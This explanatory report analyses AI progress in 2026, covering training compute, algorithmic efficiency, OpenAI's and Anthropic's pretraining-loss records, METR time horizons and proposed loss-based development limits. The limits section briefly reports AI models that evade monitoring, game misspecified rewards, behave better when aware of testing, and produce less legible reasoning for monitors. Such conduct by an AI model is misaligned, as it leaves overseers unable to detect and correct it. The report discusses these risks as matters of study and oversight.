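Benchmark scores, unlike pretraining loss, also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the higher benchmark estimate doesn't show that pretraining methods began to improve faster. The formula includes only training compute, so any gain that a reasoning model gets from extra inference compute counts as a better method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

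### Gains that belong to both

Even perfect data would not always give a unique split. Imagine a new method that is worth twice the compute at 10²³ FLOP and eight times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory moves from the old method at the smaller scale to the new method at the larger one. Measured by what the old method would have needed, its effective compute grows 800-fold. How much of that came from the method depends on which change one counts first:

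| Order of the changes | Credited to compute | Credited to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Larger run, then new method | 100 times | 8 times |
| New method, then larger run | 400 times | 2 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the method accounts for 31 percent of the progress or 10 percent, depending on which change is counted first. The disputed factor of four comes from using the new method at the larger scale, and neither change would have produced it alone. Averaging over the two orders gives a single answer, but the choice to average is a convention.

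The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends just as much on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency seems to grow by about 63 percent a year, even though no new method is introduced during the series, because the LSTMs fall further behind as the runs get larger. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models stay about twice as efficient throughout. A high rate of algorithmic progress relative to a ten-year-old design may therefore be a poor measure of how quickly today's methods are improving.

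This affects predictions of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster while the supply of chips barely grows. In many models of that process, the outcome depends on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Past estimates of efficiency come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so they include gains that would not have appeared if compute had stayed fixed. Davidson accepts this objection but argues that its importance depends on how a laboratory measures progress.

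In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the 2025 scaling curve that the older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, an efficiency gain of 3.3 times. To forecast progress with fixed compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times. The two results are fairly close because compute only tripled between the measurements. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods with recent ones, perhaps every few months, and concludes that measuring the gain with more compute introduces only a small bias.

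That criticism of applying decade-long estimates to the question seems right, but the remaining bias can still matter. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 times is 24 percent smaller than one of 3.3 times. A correction of that size would lower an estimate of 1.2 for r to about 0.9, which changes the prediction from acceleration to fading. Only a laboratory's own scaling curves can show how large the correction is, and Davidson asks companies to publish them.

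### What the laboratories report

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most 2.6 times as much, which cannot explain the difference in ability between a 2024 model and the best of 2026.

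backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification that the figure includes post-training. As another commenter there noted, "most" leaves room for larger models, and Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute of a single run can also understate what a model cost to create. If a small model learns from the output of a large one, it benefits from the large model's training too. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their benchmark estimate for this reason.

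Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with most progress coming from better methods, since finding them takes many experiments, and experiments need compute. Compute may therefore matter more to progress than one would infer from the size of the final training runs.

Google DeepMind emphasised compute more. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) attributes the model's above-trend score on an internal capability index, which had otherwise risen steadily, to more compute and greater organisational investment. Although AI wrote most of the company's production code, the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress from AI assistance, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

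The two accounts are compatible, since Kaplan described several years of growth and Google explained why one model beat a trend. Better methods could have produced much of the trend itself. Google's report is harder to reconcile with an interview its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the next month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI assistance might be contributing a lot to keeping progress steady without making it faster, or the company's view may have changed as newer models came out.

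### What this means for forecasts based on compute

Outsiders who forecast capability from compute alone often start with a wrong estimate of the compute. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter in the LessWrong thread, guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on assumptions about prices and profit margins. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate of how many chips the training needed. An outsider who overestimates a model's compute by a factor of three will also underestimate the efficiency of its methods by the same factor.

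Even when the compute figures are correct, a chart of capability against physical compute overstates the effect of compute if methods improved over the same period. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, each fourfold increase on the chart brings the benefit of a twelvefold one, so the slope is about 1.8 times too steep. The chart can still forecast well for years, as long as both keep growing at the same rates. It fails when one speeds up or slows down without the other, as when a laboratory releases a much better model without a much larger training run. The unusually fast fall in pretraining loss during 2026 may be another such case.

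Adding an efficiency term corrects the slope but introduces a large uncertainty. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, it rises 64-fold in three years. Effective compute rises about 1,300-fold over the same period if efficiency improves 2.7 times a year, and about 14,000-fold if it improves six times a year. Treating efficiency as independent of compute may also be wrong. If most of the gain comes from methods that need scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

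Regulators who use a fixed training-compute threshold to decide which models need oversight will miss more of the capable models as methods improve. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes its training is more efficient. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset a little over two years of progress in methods at 2.7 times a year, or about 15 months at six times a year.

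## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own loss records show?

Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the speedup was much greater at OpenAI. OpenAI's loss had barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's had kept falling. OpenAI's sudden drop therefore looks at least partly like catching up after a stall, though progress may also have become faster.

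### OpenAI's series

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. He wrote that the release would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

| Base model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
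| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47 percent. Most of that gain is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

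Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics was observed after the fact. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 will be hard to check because "transformative capabilities" could describe many things, but it does commit Pachocki to expecting something important within a narrow range of loss.

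### Anthropic's series

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 about a year later. The loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, were as follows:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
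| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. It leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

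The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model. Over the whole record, loss fell by 28 percent at Anthropic and 26 percent at OpenAI. Those percentages don't depend on the units, but they could be misleading if the two datasets differ in irreducible loss.

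### Measuring the break

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide partly because loss fell unevenly during the slow period. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years between GPT-4 and o3. If the earlier trend is fitted to those two years alone, the later fall is about 40 times as fast.

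A forecaster could instead draw the earlier trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, which had the lowest loss of its time. With GPT-3.5 dated to March 2022, as in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), that trend is about 0.039 a year and the ratio is 4. The trend lines are also based on release dates, so a company that started releasing models sooner after training would appear to progress faster for a while.

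Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. From the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.68 to 0.70 in 2.5 to 4 months at the faster rate, or in about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the slower rate.

### How much compute is the fall worth?

A plain power law gives a first estimate. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes

(0.90 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) = 1.184^20 ≈ 30

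times the effective compute.

The true figure is uncertain because the 2020 exponent describes small models trained on web text, and because the formula has no floor. OpenAI's code must have some irreducible loss, but its value is unknown. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), where C is compute. Applying that exponent to OpenAI's losses gives very different answers for different floors:

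| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 34 times |
| 0.65 | 100 times |

The exponent for code may differ too, so even this table understates the uncertainty.

Compute for notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows 30-fold in two and a half years and 100-fold in a little over three. GPT-6.2 Astra came out more than three and a half years after GPT-4, so ordinary growth in compute could account for the whole fall in loss, even without better methods. The timing is harder to explain, because nearly all of the improvement came at the end. Under a power law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall by less each year, so it cannot by itself make the curve suddenly steepen.

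### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was recovering from earlier trouble. It was widely understood, gw writes, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had accumulated, and used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit before. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which leaves room for several overlapping increases in scale if a large run takes three to four months.

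gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out. The published losses fit it well. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, and GPT-5.5, a much later model, scored about the same. Part of the fall measured from early 2026 was thus a return to a level that OpenAI had already reached. The disappointing training runs that journalists reported in 2024 fit the account too.

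Anthropic's record also supports it. Cotra and Denain later added that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss had kept declining before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. An industry-wide cause would probably have bent both curves by similar amounts.

The recovery account includes more compute and better methods, so they are not competing explanations. How much each contributed is unknown, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models. Better methods probably contributed more than added compute at Anthropic, given that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI may have relied more on larger training runs.

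Help from AI systems is the most consequential explanation, because better systems could further speed up AI research. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to such help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. But METR also thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

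Help from AI is a weak explanation for the start of OpenAI's break, given the timing. METR dates the break to February 2026, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development that month. Unless OpenAI was far ahead in using AI for research, its systems are very unlikely to have directed the work behind a model released that spring. They could have helped in smaller ways, such as writing code, and may have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 and its successor.

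Finally, the measurement itself may have produced the bend, as Ord suspects. One of his concerns is that OpenAI measures loss on code and has trained its recent models with more emphasis on code. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. However, Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly across open models, which suggests that measuring loss on code rather than other text makes little difference. That finding may not apply to OpenAI's models, but the faster fall in Anthropic's loss, on different data, also makes it unlikely that measurement alone produced the bend.

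OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have exaggerated one. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the higher loss per token would have hidden real progress and made the line before 2026 look too flat.

Recovery therefore seems the best explanation of the sudden start, with AI help a plausible addition later in the year. The two explanations imply different trends for 2027. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, while growing help from AI could keep it falling quickly. The internal model's result of 0.732 fits both explanations, since further progress by November would be expected under either.

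### Why is there no matching break in capability?

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index began rising faster at the start of 2026, as one might expect if base models suddenly improved several times faster. Both indices had already been rising quickly before then, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's version of the index show the mismatch. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose at about 24 points a year while the loss fell by 0.002. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, at about 17 points a year.

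METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and its capability measures in a note of December 5, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how well their base version predicts text and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Both abilities raise scores on benchmarks that let a model write as much as it needs. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026. A capability index could then rise steadily even though the source of improvement changed.

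Suppose an index rises by 16 points a year. In one period, 13 of those points come from better use of output tokens and 3 from a lower loss. In the next, 3 come from better use of output tokens and 13 from a lower loss. The index would still rise in a straight line even though the loss curve would bend sharply.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. Earlier evidence is consistent with it. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that it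 had little early data for that test, and that recent reinforcement learning (RL) may not have targeted such tasks.

According to nostalgebraist (2024) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the slope of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The gap may exist because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. RL would explain the faster rise in capability scores without help from automated AI researchers, but it cannot explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, which it does not affect.

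One could test METR's idea directly by limiting old and new models to the same small number of output tokens. If the idea is right, the trend in OpenAI's scores under that limit should bend in 2026, as the trend in its loss does. Simpler explanations are also possible. Points on a capability index are not natural units, so the same drop in loss may add more points in some parts of the scale than in others. Developers may also need time to turn a better base model into a better finished one.

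### Using loss as a shared limit

Pachocki published the series to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. For example, a developer might promise not to train a base model below a certain loss until the developer can reliably detect when such a model evades monitoring.

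Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, and a low value may be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested yet. A limit on loss, unlike one on training compute, also accounts for better pretraining methods. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped that the field would agree on common limits.

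Kaplan also wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but raises three objections to basing a limit on loss. The simplest is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as the contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. Ivanov concludes that, if open models are a guide, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, though that may still be worthwhile.

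Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the model after RL. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer could inflate it and lose almost no revenue. To get a low score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch that lie than an inflated loss.

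Independent evaluators could prevent some of this by running the tests themselves. But to compare companies against a common limit, they would need a shared set of text, and they would have to keep it secret, because a developer that obtained it could train on it or tune its model to do badly on it. Private limits for each company avoid that problem, but then no one can easily tell whether two companies have accepted equally strict ones.

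The most contested objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier RL on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks, and a mistake in the rewards for even one can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. Kaplan cites automated audits of four models post-trained together as evidence that better base models are easier to align. A lower audit score means less misaligned behaviour.

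| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Stronger base models score better, but there are only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts the concern but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is greater at a given level of capability. Showing this would require comparing a strong base model given light RL with an equally capable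 model made from a weaker base with heavy RL.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another effect that Kaplan describes. While a limit holds, developers could find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit rises, so the pause would have delayed it less than intended.

Pachocki never meant his limits to rest on loss alone, which narrows his disagreement with Kaplan. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them, with access to unreleased models. Kaplan also supports having a company wait some days before it uses a new internal model for AI research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already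 said on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

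## How well do forecasts from capability trends hold up?

Forecasts from capability trends have often been useful about a year ahead, but they have missed changes in the pace of progress, and their largest errors have been underestimates. A forecaster plots published scores against release dates and extends the line, without needing to know how developers trained the models. The scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning and better methods, which loss curves and compute figures can leave out, but the method doesn't explain why progress should continue at the same rate.

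### Putting many models on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI gives a formula for a similar index of mathematics scores, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

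1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a is 1 throughout. Model A gets half of an easy test right, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, which we set to 0. Model B gets 88 percent on the same test, so its ability is 2. B gets half of a harder test right, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model C gets 88 percent on the harder test, so its ability is 4. B's results on both tests put A and C on one scale, even though A and C never took the same test.

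Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first published figures, but GPT-5.2 leads by 0.3 in later data. Both gaps are within the margin of error.

METR's time horizons use working time as the scale. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, pays skilled people to do the tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

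success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and k is the steepness. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5 the two were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. Those figures give a k of about 0.8, which is a shallow curve. It implies that GPT-5 would complete 36 percent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 13 percent of tasks ten times as long.

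### A test of the time-horizon trend

In March 2025, METR put the best model's time horizon at about one hour and reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, gives three more doubling times.

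| Trend, extended from one hour in March 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 47 hours |
| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | about 120 hours |

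The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly four. It would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months late. Only this row tests a forecast made in advance, because the other rows rely on models released after March 2025.

The 131-day row comes closest, but that doesn't show the trend is right, because METR changed the tasks and horizons from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the previous tasks in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 by November would mean a doubling time of about eight months, less than half the pace that METR found. Either the new tasks give lower horizons or the 12-hour estimate was too high. The estimate could quite possibly have been too high, since its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

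A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 implies one of about 34 minutes in March 2025, if the 3.6-month trend held exactly. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at that time, was 32 to 106 minutes. The measurement therefore rules out the seven-month trend fairly convincingly, but it is consistent with doubling times of both 3.6 and 4.3 months.

### How much depends on the tasks and the people timed?

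METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

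Doubling times are steadier than horizons because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon and leaves the ratio between models unchanged. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons may have grown faster than the published trend.

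The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time more than uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. When METR increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4's time horizon went down and GPT-5's went up by 55 percent. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

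Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in 2024, so part of the rapid growth that year probably came from crossing this range. Growth since then has required larger increases in the difficulty of tasks that models can complete.

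None of this shows that the trend holds for other kinds of work. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

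METR's Ajeya Cotra describes a further difficulty with forecasting performance on very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split a project of many months into parts. An AI system that can do week-long tasks and manage the division of work might therefore complete projects far longer than its measured horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this will work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

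### Did progress speed up once or twice?

The clearest break in the ECI trend came in September 2024, with the first reasoning models. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the slower rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in June 2024 would have expected a best score of about 142 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about 20 points higher, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

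The faster line then held up very well. A line through the scores of o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 predicts 162.4 for the date of Fable 5's release, which is very close to Fable 5's actual score. That score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the close match is partly luck, but the slope was clearly right.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether forecasters should expect this kind of acceleration to continue. It fitted eight types of curve to the earlier part of each record and measured their errors on later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well as separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but these curves give very different forecasts when extended a few years. The three measures that had sped up also concentrate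 on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic raised the possibility of another acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on AECI, the company's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's progress were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's, which was about well-specified tasks.

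Forecasts depend heavily on which models are included in the fit. Public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A LessWrong user redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. Because a jump happens only once, extending the steepest line through it would overstate later progress.

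nostalgebraist offers the most serious challenge to METR's interpretation. If the best models in the industry had sped up twofold in 2024 and twofold again in 2025, progress would now be four times as fast as at the start. It is not. OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and became the leader, so its trend looked like the industry's. Anthropic's speedup came only in late 2025, and it allowed the company to catch up and then take the lead. Each laboratory sped up once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to help from AI agents, which were too weak in 2024, so perhaps Anthropic's break was also the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

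METR's own figures partly support this. The speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. There is no second acceleration in time horizons either, since a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024, though the tasks differ.

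But METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and attributed most of the current speedup to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its new slope should hold steady, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's slope should keep rising, and OpenAI's should rise again too.

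### Which way have forecasters erred?

The best-known miss concerns MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best model then solved about 7 percent of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent in June 2022, close to the level forecast for three years later. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1 percent when the result was 67.5, but overestimated it on a test of recognizing images altered to cause errors, predicting 70.4 percent when the result was 66.6.

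A larger tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other subjects. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, despite their general forecasting skill. The typical superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical specialist expected it in 2030. An AI system did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 10 percent, and specialists had given them about 25 percent.

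In 2025, by contrast, people who expected rapid progress overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, would reach 85 percent by the end of August. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the score had risen from about 64 percent to only 75, roughly half the expected gain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

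According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, after seeing a slower year than some arguments had implied. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, and its figure for all developers was 1.4 times. Mowshowitz puts this acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which had been too optimistic about SWE-bench.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct a forecast that looks wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above 40. Opus 4.6's 12-hour result in February made this look much too cautious, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. November's measurement of up to 27 hours was far closer to the original forecast. The new tasks prevent a strict comparison,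 but the February result had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which was weak grounds for a fourfold revision.

### Can the inputs keep growing until 2030?

The trends have run alongside roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute, which has physical and financial limits. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, median estimate (FLOP) |
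|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

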